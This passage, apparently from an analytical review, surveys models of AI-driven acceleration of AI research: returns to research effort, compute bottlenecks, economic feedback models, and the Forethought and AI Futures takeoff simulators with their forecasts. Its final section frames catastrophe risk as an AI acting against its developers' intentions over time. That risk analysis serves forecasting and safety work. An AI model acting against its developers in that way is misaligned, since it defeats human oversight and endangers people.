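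It's hard to decide whose work to count as research effort. Erdil and colleagues point out that the effort behind a chess engine could be that of the handful of people working on the best engines or of everyone who writes game-playing programs. In a young field, the narrow group usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing. The choice can therefore change the estimate of r a lot, and the data are often too weak to determine which choice is right.

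The Jones equation may also not hold when growth is very fast. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) notes that researchers have tested it against growth of a few percent a year, while an intelligence explosion would involve rates many times higher. The paper also warns that software and compute have grown together, so some of the progress that researchers attribute to better algorithms may have come from more compute.

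### Progress that depends on scale

Experiments now support that last concern. An earlier study estimated that the training efficiency of language models rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce this estimate by removing or replacing one improvement at a time in small models and measuring how much more compute the models then needed to reach the same performance.

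Most improvements saved less than half the compute on their own. All of them together made a small model 7.9 times as efficient, less than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their individual gains. Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other studies for improvements they hadn't tested, but could still explain less than a hundredfold gain.

They found much of the missing progress by training models of different sizes. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, beats the older LSTM design by a margin that grows with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to the compute developers used in 2023, the combined efficiency gain from all the changes is about 3,360-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size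 and training data account for 88 percent of that gain.

The largest model in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the extrapolation is long and the exact size of the gain is uncertain. But the finding that the gain depends on scale doesn't rely on the longest part of the extrapolation.

This matters for r because self-sustaining acceleration has to happen without growth in compute. If new algorithms have improved efficiency mainly because developers kept moving to larger training runs, past efficiency growth overstates what AI researchers could achieve on a fixed number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth rates from this work: 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. In their calibration, those rates would lower r to 0.8 and 0.4 respectively, and raise the threshold to 18 and 42 percent. Forethought's fourth adjustment is meant to correct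 for the same problem, and it cuts r by a little under half.

The growth rate of efficiency may have no single correct value, because it depends on which architecture is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern Transformers, each with more compute than the last. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, while their advantage over a slightly simpler Transformer stays at twofold. Dividing these two growth rates by the same growth in effort gives a positive r in the first case and zero in the second.

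Cunningham and colleagues offer a good reason not to take the pessimistic reading too far. Labs may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected more compute every year and looked for algorithms that would use it. If compute stopped growing, human or AI researchers would have a reason to look instead for algorithms that make better use of small training runs. Past data can't show how many such algorithms exist.

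### Experiments and data requests

Ho and Whitfill argue that more statistical work on the existing data won't settle much, and that researchers should run experiments. They propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each team improves its algorithms. This would show how much progress depends on compute, which is hard to tell from the existing data because staff, compute and efficiency have all grown together. They also propose testing whether methods that work in small training runs keep working in large ones, and holding the training data fixed to find out how much of the apparent progress in algorithms comes from better data. They accept that some of these tests would need a training run as large as the biggest commercial ones, which very few organisations can afford.

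Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper alternatives to varying the number of people on a team. Labs could vary the amount of AI labour the team gets. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster their work would go with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. The answers would be opinions, but from people who regularly make these trade-offs.

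They also list data that labs could publish without revealing much about their methods. The main items are how fast algorithmic efficiency is growing inside the lab, how research spending divides between people, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Separate figures for researchers and engineers would also help. So would figures for the compute used to train models since 2024, for which outsiders have only uncertain estimates.

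The breakdown of spending could change the calibration considerably. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the company knows what part of total research spending goes to this coding. If it were 5 percent and the growth continued at that pace for a year, measured effort would grow about 4.5-fold instead of threefold, r would fall to 0.7, and the threshold would rise to 21 percent. The lower r could still be misleading, because such a sudden jump breaks the assumption of steady growth and gives efficiency little time to respond.

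The most useful single experiment might be a randomised trial of the third link in the loop, the effect of AI capability on research. A lab could give some teams its newest model and others an older one, then compare how much research they complete. Models eight points apart on the index would be a better choice than models one point apart, because a gain of 9 percent per point would compound to a twofold difference in output and a gain of 15 percent to a threefold one. Those would be much easier to tell apart than differences of 9 and 15 percent.

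## Adding bottlenecks and the wider economy

The growth equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so a thousand times as many AI researchers means a thousand times as much effort. But AI research also needs computing power for experiments, and better software doesn't create more chips, so a chip shortage could weaken the feedback. The wider economy has the opposite effect, because AI that raises output also helps pay for more chips and research. An r above 1 may therefore not be enough for self-sustaining acceleration in a model that includes a chip shortage, and may not be necessary in one that includes the wider economy.

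### More researchers on the same chips

Economists often combine two inputs with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. For research labour L and research compute K, it gives research effort F as

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

γ is the weight on compute, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the scarce one restricts the total. At σ = 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use its limit as σ approaches 1, which is K^γ × L^(1−γ).

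Suppose compute and research labour have equal weight and both start at 1. AI then multiplies research labour by 1,000 while compute stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, both exponents become −1, and effort is 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or about 2. If σ is 1, effort is the square root of 1,000, or about 32. If σ is 2, effort is (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)², or about 266.

| Research labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
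|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 17 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 88 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Highest possible effort | 2 | 512 | no limit | no limit |

A tenfold increase in labour gives fairly similar results in all four columns, so early experience with AI researchers may not show which column applies. The column for 0.9 also shows why 1 shouldn't be treated as a sharp threshold in practice. Any σ below 1 caps research effort, but at 0.9 the cap is 512 times the starting level, and a lot could happen before anybody reached it.

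Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what σ means for explosive growth when AI can do all the research and the amount of compute is fixed. In terms of r, their conditions are:

- If σ is above 1, r has to be above 1, as in the model without compute. Labour eventually becomes so plentiful that the fixed compute hardly matters.
- If σ is 1, r has to be above 1 divided by labour's weight. With equal weights, this means above 2.
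- If σ is below 1, no value of r is high enough as long as ideas keep getting harder to find.

The exception in the last case is a world where each discovery makes further proportional gains easier. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then cause an explosion even without AI.

The bottleneck also slows progress. In the earlier case with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3, efficiency triples in a year at first, and a thousandfold gain takes 2.7 years. If half the weight goes to compute that never grows, the same gain takes about 4.2 years when σ is 2, 6.3 years when σ is 1, and 14 years when σ is 0.5. Progress can still accelerate when σ is 2, but it starts more slowly because labour has to grow for a while before it depends less on compute.

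### Evidence from four AI laboratories

Whitfill and Wu then try to estimate σ using 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. A lab that keeps its costs down should use more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, and σ measures the size of that response. For example, if wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute and compute per researcher rises by 2.6 percent, σ is 2.6.

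That is close to their first estimate, 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes. But this version assumes that a unit of compute is as useful to researchers today as it was ten years ago. Frontier models are now far larger, and an experiment that was informative in 2016 may reveal little about a model thousands of times the size. In their second version, Whitfill and Wu replace compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, calculated as research compute divided by the compute used for training. The estimate is then −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

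The results of the two versions differ because they use different prices to interpret the same history. The first uses the price of computing power, which fell sharply relative to wages while labs spent a growing share of their money on it. On this measure, labs were switching to the cheaper input, as they would if it could substitute for staff. The second uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because frontier models grew so quickly. On this measure, labs spent a growing share on the input that was becoming more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't replace it with staff.

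It's hard to choose between them. The first uses better data, but controlling for the size of training runs moves the estimate from 2.58 to about zero, which shouldn't happen if the first describes research correctly. The second has a serious data problem, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. Based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed that every lab used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, so they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

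Even the 2024 figure is in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one rather than one to three. A different ratio wouldn't change either estimate if it had stayed constant for the whole decade. But if outsiders can't agree on the ratio for one company in one year, there's little reason to be confident that it stayed constant at four companies over the decade.

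Whitfill and Wu report that their robustness checks give qualitatively similar results, and most of them do. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers the first estimate to 1.49, and using only DeepMind data gives 2.30. However, a different way of calculating compute prices puts the estimate below 1, at 0.89. The margin of error includes 1, so this check weakens the case that the inputs are substitutes but doesn't show that they are complements. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

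AI might also ease the bottleneck by running experiments more cleverly. If researchers can predict how a method will work at full size from a test a thousandth as large, the same chips allow a thousand times as many useful experiments. A fixed level of skill at this would not change the conditions for an explosion. But if AI researchers kept getting better at it, the same hardware would support more and more useful experiments, and the second version would be too pessimistic. This requires small experiments to remain informative, which is doubtful for improvements whose benefits appear only at scale.

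Compute for experiments is only one possible bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues add the compute needed to run AI researchers and the supply of good training data. Human labour could be another if AI remains poor at parts of research such as judging which questions are worth pursuing. They also point out that it is possible to tell whether progress is accelerating by itself today without knowing the whole production function, although the function's shape affects how long an acceleration can last.

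### Research sectors that help one another

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network of sectors. Progress in one sector can make research in another more productive, which creates a technological feedback loop. For example, better chips help software researchers, and better software helps chip designers. There is also an economic feedback loop, because higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the tendency of ideas to get harder to find.

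Two sectors can accelerate together even if progress in each would fade on its own. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1 percent rise in software efficiency makes software improve 0.7 percent faster and hardware 0.4 percent faster, while a 1 percent rise in hardware efficiency makes hardware improve 0.7 percent faster and software 0.4 percent faster. Each sector alone has an E of 0.7, so its progress would fade. But if efficiency rises by 1 percent in both, both improve 1.1 percent faster, and progress accelerates.

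The general test is to put all these percentages into a matrix and compute its dominant eigenvalue, which plays the role of E for the whole network. In the example it is 1.1. If hardware still helps software but software does nothing for hardware, the eigenvalue drops to 0.7, however much hardware helps, because the two sectors no longer form a loop. A modeller therefore can't judge the network by counting strong links, since only links that are part of a loop can sustain an acceleration.

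The economic loop works the same way, and Cunningham and colleagues show how to add it to their condition. They add up the strengths of three kinds of feedback: AI capability speeds up algorithmic research, output pays for more training compute and data, and output pays for more research compute. Progress accelerates by itself if the total is above 1. Their figures for the first kind, 9 percent per point of capability against a threshold of 15, give it a strength of about 0.6.

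The economy would have to supply the remaining 0.4. If compute makes up two thirds of research effort and extra data contribute nothing, each point of capability would have to raise output by about 4 percent. For a whole economy, this is an enormous effect, since a single tripling of algorithmic efficiency, worth about 7 points, would raise GDP by nearly a third. A 4 percent gain per point is much easier to imagine for one AI company's revenue, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that such company-level feedback already exists. But one company can buy more chips without raising their price much, which is harder for the whole industry. Cunningham and colleagues leave the economic loops out of their main calibration, partly because they expect the larger ones to be slower.

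Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and the other sectors 5 percent automated, growth reaches infinity within six years. This does not mean that automating 5 percent of the economy would be enough, because the result also depends on AI doing all of the software research. The simulation assumes this full automation and doesn't predict when it will happen.

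Bottlenecks don't overturn this result if AI automates tasks fast enough. Suppose the economy consists of many equally important tasks with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them, AI can do any automated task in unlimited amounts, and workers stay in their old jobs. Once AI has automated half the tasks, total output can at most double, because the output of the other half hasn't grown. At 90 percent the limit is tenfold, and at 99 percent it is a hundredfold. Continued automation therefore keeps raising the limit. The bottleneck is lasting only if some tasks can never be automated, or if the last ones take very long to automate.

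### Fast AI research in a slow economy

In the models so far, capability is a single number, so an AI that gets better at research also gets better at everything else. Cunningham and colleagues separate *narrow* capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones have to feed back into AI research for efficiency to accelerate. An acceleration inside AI labs may therefore have little effect on the wider economy.

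This could happen if efficiency gains translate less and less into broad capabilities. Suppose that E is 1.3, so algorithmic efficiency accelerates by itself, but that each 1 percent rise in efficiency reduces the effect of further gains on broad capabilities by 0.4 percent. After a thousandfold gain, efficiency is growing about eight times as fast as at the start, while broad capabilities are growing only half as fast as they were at the start. Both can accelerate by themselves only if E minus the rate of this decline is above 1, and here it is 1.3 − 0.4 = 0.9.

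Cunningham and colleagues find such a split plausible because computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation tasks. The quick checks that help AI improve algorithms also work for much of coding and mathematics. Many other jobs have no quick check and too little suitable training data, so AI may improve at them more slowly. They admit that separating the two kinds of capability is a strong simplification. Skills learned on easily checked tasks might carry over to others, and faster progress in coding and mathematics would have its own, very uneven economic effects.

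Ordinary GDP growth is therefore weak evidence that AI research isn't accelerating. We also can't safely infer rapid economic growth from accelerating AI research, because models that represent capability with a single number build in that link by assumption. Knowing which capabilities make AI dangerous would help in assessing risk. If narrow research skills are enough, danger could grow quickly while economic statistics still look normal.

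### Two simulations of the whole economy

*GATE*, Epoch AI's model of automation, starts with money rather than algorithms. It has three parts that form a loop:

1. Investment in chips, chip research and software research increases the stock of effective compute.
2. More compute lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks, and lets each automated task have more "digital workers".
3. The extra output leaves more money to invest in the first part.

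*GATE* treats tasks as complements, so the ones AI can't do yet hold back the rest. How much they hold back depends on what happens to displaced workers. Users can choose between two extremes, in which workers either never leave their original task or all move smoothly to the remaining ones. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5 and 90 percent of tasks automated, the combined output of all tasks can rise up to tenfold if workers stay and up to a hundredfold if they move, because each remaining task then has ten times as many workers. These limits are for labour tasks only, and GDP would rise less if capital or land were also scarce.

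By default, *GATE* produces economic growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Epoch AI considers "extremely unlikely". The figure is high partly because a *social planner*, an imaginary decision-maker who wants to maximise everyone's consumption over time, makes all the investment decisions. The planner knows how automation will unfold and counts all the benefits of research, including those a private company couldn't profit from, so it invests very heavily today. Optional settings make the planner uncertain about automation or make it ignore part of the return on research, and both reduce investment.

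*GATE* also leaves out some sources of growth. It holds productivity unrelated to AI constant and doesn't include AI automating research in fields such as medicine or materials. The model's growth figures are therefore not an upper bound, even though Epoch AI thinks the default figures are much too high for the next few years.

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for RAND, compares two futures. In "Tool World", AI makes human researchers more productive but can't work without them. In "Agent World", AI can replace both workers and researchers, and more compute means more AI agents. Sytsma simulated both futures 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, using Monte Carlo draws from wide parameter ranges.

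On average, the economy grows by 5.8 percent a year with agents and 2.0 percent with tools, a gap of 3.8 percentage points. The median gap is only 2.6 points because a few runs with explosive growth pull up the average. Those runs have an even larger effect on average GDP, which in 2045 is about 3.6 times as large in Agent World. The median gap would compound to an economy only about two thirds larger, which better describes a typical run.

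The number of full-time AI workers that one unit of compute can support is the best predictor of the gap. Sytsma varies this number by a factor of 1,000 and classifies it as highly speculative. The share of GDP invested in compute, which ranges from 0.3 to 10 percent, is also among the most important parameters. Tool World grows slightly faster in about 2 percent of runs, typically when agents are inefficient and compute is scarce. The 2 percent figure depends on the parameter ranges Sytsma chose.

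Sytsma also finds an apparent threshold. Where agents make up at least 90 percent of the research workforce, yearly growth in 2045 is at least 25 percentage points higher than in Tool World, while modest shares bring only small gains. Sytsma suggests that partial adoption may capture only a fraction of the benefits. The comparison isn't strong evidence for this, because runs with so many AI researchers mostly have cheap agents or heavy investment, which would raise growth anyway. Isolating the effect of adoption would require varying the share of AI researchers while holding the other inputs fixed.

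In all 1,000 runs of Agent World, AI agents and human workers are perfect substitutes (an infinite elasticity of substitution). Sytsma notes that growth would probably be significantly lower if they were complements. *GATE* treats tasks as complements but produces much faster growth. The difference in how the two models treat investment probably explains much of this. *GATE*'s planner can invest in AI as soon as the returns justify it, while each of Sytsma's runs fixes the share of GDP that goes to compute. In *GATE*, AI can also eventually automate every task, which removes the human bottleneck. Comparing substitution assumptions across models therefore also requires comparing who invests and how quickly automation spreads.

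Agent World also assumes that developers have solved how to keep AI safe and under control. None of its runs contains a catastrophe, so its growth advantage is meant as an upper bound on the economic benefits of autonomous AI and does not measure the risk. Sytsma calculates that Tool World's unmodelled advantages, such as greater safety, would have to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times 2025 GDP to make up for the growth lost until 2045. The lower figure applies to a very risk-averse decision-maker, who gives little weight to the few runs with spectacular growth. If the difference in growth continues after 2045, the range rises to 2.4 to 7.7 times GDP.

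## Running a takeoff simulation from start to finish

A takeoff simulator applies a growth equation repeatedly, which gives dates and speeds instead of a general condition for acceleration. An early example is Tom Davidson's 2023 model, which Epoch AI coded and ran. Each step calculates what share of research tasks AI can do, how much that speeds up work on software and chips, and how capable the next AI will be. With Davidson's original inputs, AI that can do almost everything people can do arrives in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts the updated result in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

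Two newer simulators start at different points. Forethought's, by Davidson and Houlden, covers only what happens after AI has automated AI research. The AI Futures Project's starts from the present, so it also has to predict when that automation will happen.

### What goes into Forethought's simulation

Forethought's simulation starts on the day a company deploys AI that can do all of its AI research. Thirty AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, replace each human researcher, so research labour rises 900-fold. The company's compute stays constant from then on, and nobody pauses the work to check that the systems are safe.

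The model measures progress in doublings of "software". One doubling is any improvement as useful as running twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Labour and compute have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 1. Normally, r would then have to be above 2 for progress to accelerate, but Forethought's median r of 1.2 already includes the slowdown from fixed compute, so the threshold for this r is still 1.

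In Forethought's equation, a 900-fold increase in labour makes research about 15 times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by 2.8, and having each one think 30 times as fast multiplies it by another 5.5. Surveys gave a similar range. Five AI researchers' estimates of the overall effect imply a 10-fold speed-up of software progress, but their estimates for the separate sources of the speed-up imply 28-fold. Forethought chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI will probably have already found some of the easy improvements.

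### One step, then a whole year

Forethought assumes that software has recently doubled every three months. Epoch AI's estimate for training efficiency is eight or nine months, which Forethought shortens for the same two reasons that it raised r (smarter models and improvements made after training). With an eightfold speed-up, the first doubling takes 11.4 days. The next one follows from this rule:

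next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

Here p is the number of times the pace doubles when research labour doubles, with a median of 0.3. If r is 1.2, the exponent is −0.05, so the second doubling takes 11.0 days.

The simulation then lowers r. Half of recent AI progress came from software, so a year of overall progress equals two years of software progress, or eight doublings. Forethought's median distance to the limits of software is 11 years of overall progress, or 88 doublings. r must reach zero at the limit, so each doubling lowers it by 1.2/88, or about 0.014, which leaves r at 1.186 for the next step.

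Repeating this step with every input at its median gives a brief acceleration. After 15 doublings, r falls below 1, and software is doubling every 8.6 days, only a third faster than at the start. Progress then slows, and by the end of the first year a doubling takes 17 days. Three years' worth of AI progress takes 7.3 months, and the first year brings 4.4 years' worth. For comparison, about three years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

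So most of the compression in the median case comes from the initial speed-up, and the feedback mainly keeps that speed-up from fading too soon. Rerunning the simulation with one input at a time moved to the end of its range shows how much each input matters.

| Input | Range sampled (median) | First-year progress, low end | First-year progress, high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up | 2 to 32 (8) | 1.1 years | 6.7 years |
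| Returns to research, r | 0.4 to 3.6 (1.2) | 1.0 years | 11 years (the limit) |
| Distance to the limits | 6 to 16 years (11) | 3.4 years | 5.2 years |
| Gain from more labour, p | 0.15 to 0.6 (0.3) | 4.3 years | 4.5 years |

Forethought is least sure of the distance to the limits, but over a single year this input changes the result much less than r or the initial speed-up does.

Forethought then runs a Monte Carlo simulation over all four inputs. At least three years of AI progress happen within one year in 57 percent of runs, and within four months in 41 percent. At least ten years of progress happen within one year in 18 percent of runs, and within four months in 12 percent. Forethought advises taking at most one significant figure seriously. It concludes that progress averaged over a year could easily be three times as fast as now and might be ten times as fast, but wouldn't be 30 times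 as fast without a major change in how AI works.

The ten-year figure is less stable than the three-year one. In a variant where AI speeds up research gradually over the five years before full automation, the chance of three years of progress in one barely changes, at 59 percent, but the chance of ten years in one rises to 32 percent. Forethought attributes the rise to a higher r, with a median of 1.7, because this variant starts earlier, when software is further from its limits. Forethought says its overall conclusion is unchanged, which seems fair for the three-year result but a bit generous for the ten-year one.

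### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model simulates a leading AI company from today onwards. It measures capability as effective compute, which is the company's training compute multiplied by its software efficiency. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, sets out the model's equations in a comment on the forum version of the announcement, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

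In the first stage, AI automates coding. The original version sets the date of the Automated Coder using METR's time horizons, which measure how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that AI can complete with a given reliability. The model converts the trend in horizons over time into a trend over effective compute, then extends it to find the effective compute at which the horizon is long enough for an Automated Coder. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve, which has to match AI's estimated effect on coding today and reach 100 percent at that level of effective compute.

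It's hard to say what horizon is long enough. Eli Lifland, one of the model's developers, argues for about 130 years of human work, while his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo uses a much lower figure. Kwa thinks even three years would be more than enough to make something other than coding the bottleneck. If horizons double every four months, raising the requirement from three years to 130 would delay the Automated Coder by nearly two years. The shape of the trend matters even more. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 inputs, assuming a constant doubling time instead of a shrinking one moves the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034.

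Faster coding lets the company run more experiments, but only up to a point, because coding labour can't fully replace experiment compute (the elasticity of substitution between them is about 0.87). Doubling the number of coders also raises useful coding labour by only about 40 percent.

In the second stage, AI automates *research taste*, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. Research effort is taste multiplied by the number of experiments, and software efficiency then follows the Jones equation. Lifland's median assumption is that a researcher better than 99.9 percent of colleagues gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a median one. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and the company replaces researchers once AI is better than they are. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, which matches the best human researcher and makes human staff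 unnecessary.

The third stage is a feedback loop in which better taste produces better software, which in turn improves taste. Let m be the number of doublings of taste from one doubling of effective compute. If only taste improves, progress accelerates when m is greater than β. Lifland's median values are 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β. The ratio m/β plays the role of r and comes to 0.79, so each doubling of research speed takes about 20 percent longer than the last. But the uncertainty is wide, and the doublings get faster in 38 percent of his simulations.

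The equations extend taste far beyond any human example. The model roughly implies that a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas 50 times as good, and Kwa doubts that anyone knows whether this is true. The AI Futures Project adds an upper limit on taste, and its survey of only 12 respondents suggests that the pattern holds within the human range.

### What each author's inputs produce

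With Lifland's December 2025 inputs, the model's median date for the Automated Coder was late 2030. He put his own forecast at mid-2032 to allow for possible errors in the model and a possible shortage of training data. But he shortened the model's forecast of the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, which it defines as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional on virtually all cognitive tasks. The model gave a 43 percent chance of getting there within three years, and he raised it to 60 percent, mainly because AI could also speed up chip design and production. Kwa reports that the median run took five years but that Lifland's own median was two. The two-year figure therefore mostly reflects Lifland's judgment of what the simulation leaves out.

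Kokotajlo kept the model's median of late 2029 for the Automated Coder but widened the range, and he expected a slightly faster takeoff than the model predicted. By the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median had moved up to mid-2028, and Lifland's had become earlier by a similar amount.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two alternatives to time horizons, one based on AI company revenue and the other on how much AI speeds up coding. The coding method is simple enough to check by hand. Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes engineers twice as fast, that the extra speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19 times their speed without AI. That takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in about May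 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which Anthropic's staff surveys suggest, the date would be November 2027.

All three methods give similar dates, which the AI Futures Project finds somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weak evidence, though, because the same people chose the inputs for each method. They mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing them, but acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

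The latest version, from November 2026, concerns the end of the second stage. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows AI down. In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, gave only a 50 percent chance of one arriving before 2029. The forecasts changed after METR estimated that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as in the past (range 1.3 to 3 times) and that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration comes from AI. The group published quickly and warns that its modelling may contain errors.

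Not everyone accepts the new date. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, the part that would best show whether the acceleration can continue. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI than METR's trend suggests, and that the gap is growing. Naam's argument counts heavily against the original horizon method, but it affects the November forecast less directly because that forecast relies on an estimate of the speed of progress inside a company.

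### The two simulators compared

| | Forethought | AI Futures Model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | AI that can do all AI research | The present |
| Compute | Constant | Grows, but more slowly in later years |
| AI's effect on chip production and the economy | Left out | Left out |
| Main data | Growth of research effort and efficiency in computer vision | Time horizons, later also coding speed-ups and revenue |
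| Main judgments | Initial speed-up, adjustments to r, limits of software | Requirements for an Automated Coder, growth of research taste |
| Chance that AI research alone keeps accelerating at first | About 60% | 38% (Lifland, December 2025) |
| What ends the acceleration | r falls as software nears its limits | Ideas get harder to find faster than taste improves, or taste reaches its limits |

The 60 and 38 percent figures measure slightly different things. Forethought counts every software improvement and converts it into extra workers. The AI Futures Project includes only better taste in its condition, because it expects coding to matter less and less once experiment compute is scarce. It also considers taste a more natural measure than a number of workers. Using taste avoids the questionable conversion into workers, but taste is harder to measure, so the estimate is questionable too.

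As a rough comparison, if we put Lifland's median values of m and β into Forethought's simulation and leave the other inputs alone, the first year brings 2.2 years of AI progress instead of 4.4. The units don't match exactly, but this suggests that the disagreement about feedback changes the first year's progress by about a factor of two. In the AI Futures Model itself, growing compute makes up some of the difference, so many of its runs reach superintelligence fairly quickly even though progress from taste alone would fade.

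METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) tests how much a takeoff depends on the more speculative stages. It simplifies the AI Futures Model, uses deliberately conservative assumptions, and doesn't require full coding automation or superhuman research taste. If compute growth and algorithmic progress continue at current rates, AI does more than 99 percent of AI research by late 2032 in the median run. In most runs, research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high by 2035. A slower takeoff therefore doesn't require a closed feedback loop, but it does require compute to keep growing.

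### Choices that change the output

The starting point determines which gains are still available. A simulation that starts at full automation may count easy improvements that earlier AI will already have made. One that starts from the present has to account for any contribution AI already makes. Until August, the AI Futures Model treated today's pace as what human researchers would achieve alone. If AI already contributes, effective compute has been growing faster than it would with human researchers alone, so the model underestimated how much of it each gain in horizon required and predicted the Automated Coder too early.

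Changing a takeoff's start date can also change its speed. When Kwa made longer horizons harder to reach, the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence rose from 2.7 years to more than four. A developer of the model got almost the same slowdown by changing a different input that also delayed the Automated Coder until about 2040. This is probably because compute grows more slowly by then.

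Forethought's step size of one doubling works well because the steps get shorter as progress speeds up. A monthly step would contain about three doublings even in the median case. Treating the pace as constant within each doubling still makes the simulation understate the speed of accelerating progress. The error in a doubling time is about 2 percent at median inputs and about 16 percent with r and p both at the top of their ranges.

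A bigger problem is that the steps can become impossibly short. If r starts at 3.6 and the other inputs stay at their medians, software doubles every 19 minutes at the peak. In a Forethought variant, AI developers use some of the software gains to shorten training, but the fastest doubling still takes only about 50 minutes. This variant sets no minimum training time. If no doubling could take less than a week, the first year in this run would bring 6.4 years of progress instead of 11. The AI Futures Model now simulates training runs explicitly, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

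Modellers also have to decide which inputs should vary together. Forethought samples r and p separately, although both contain the same parameters, because its evidence is about r as a whole. The AI Futures Project links fast progress in coding to fast progress in taste, so early arrival and fast takeoff tend to occur in the same runs. In 17 percent of all Lifland's December runs, each doubling took less than about 0.7 times as long as the last. Among the runs that reached a superhuman coder (a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder) in 2027, the share was 35 percent. Kokotajlo isn't sure the link is right, because if AI arrives late, companies will have accumulated far more compute, which could make takeoff faster.

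Finally, a median doesn't show how widely a simulation's results vary. Lifland's adjusted forecast in December 2025 had a median of mid-2032 for an Automated Coder, with a 10 percent chance of one by mid-2027 and a 10 percent chance of one arriving only after 2085. The range extends so late partly because, in the model, compute and staff grow more slowly in later years. The AI Futures Project explains that signs of slower progress could therefore make its forecast less certain by spreading the probability over more years. In Forethought's simulation, the run with median inputs passes three years of progress well before the end of the first year, but 43 percent of the sampled runs never make that much progress in any single year.

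## Turning capability growth into a probability of catastrophe

A takeoff simulation produces dates and speeds. To turn these into a probability of catastrophe, a modeller assigns a hazard rate to each point on the growth path. The same growth equation can make fast growth look safer or more dangerous than slow growth, depending on what determines the hazard rate.

### Danger from time and danger from progress

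Gan follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* in separating two kinds of danger. *State hazard* is the danger of using an AI of a given capability. It accumulates over time, because each extra month of use gives the AI more chances to act against its developers' intentions. *Step hazard* is the danger of training a stronger AI whose properties nobody knows yet. It accumulates with each gain in capability, however long the gain takes. Gan compares state hazard to the danger of each day a mountaineer spends at high altitude, and step hazard to the danger of each stretch climbed.

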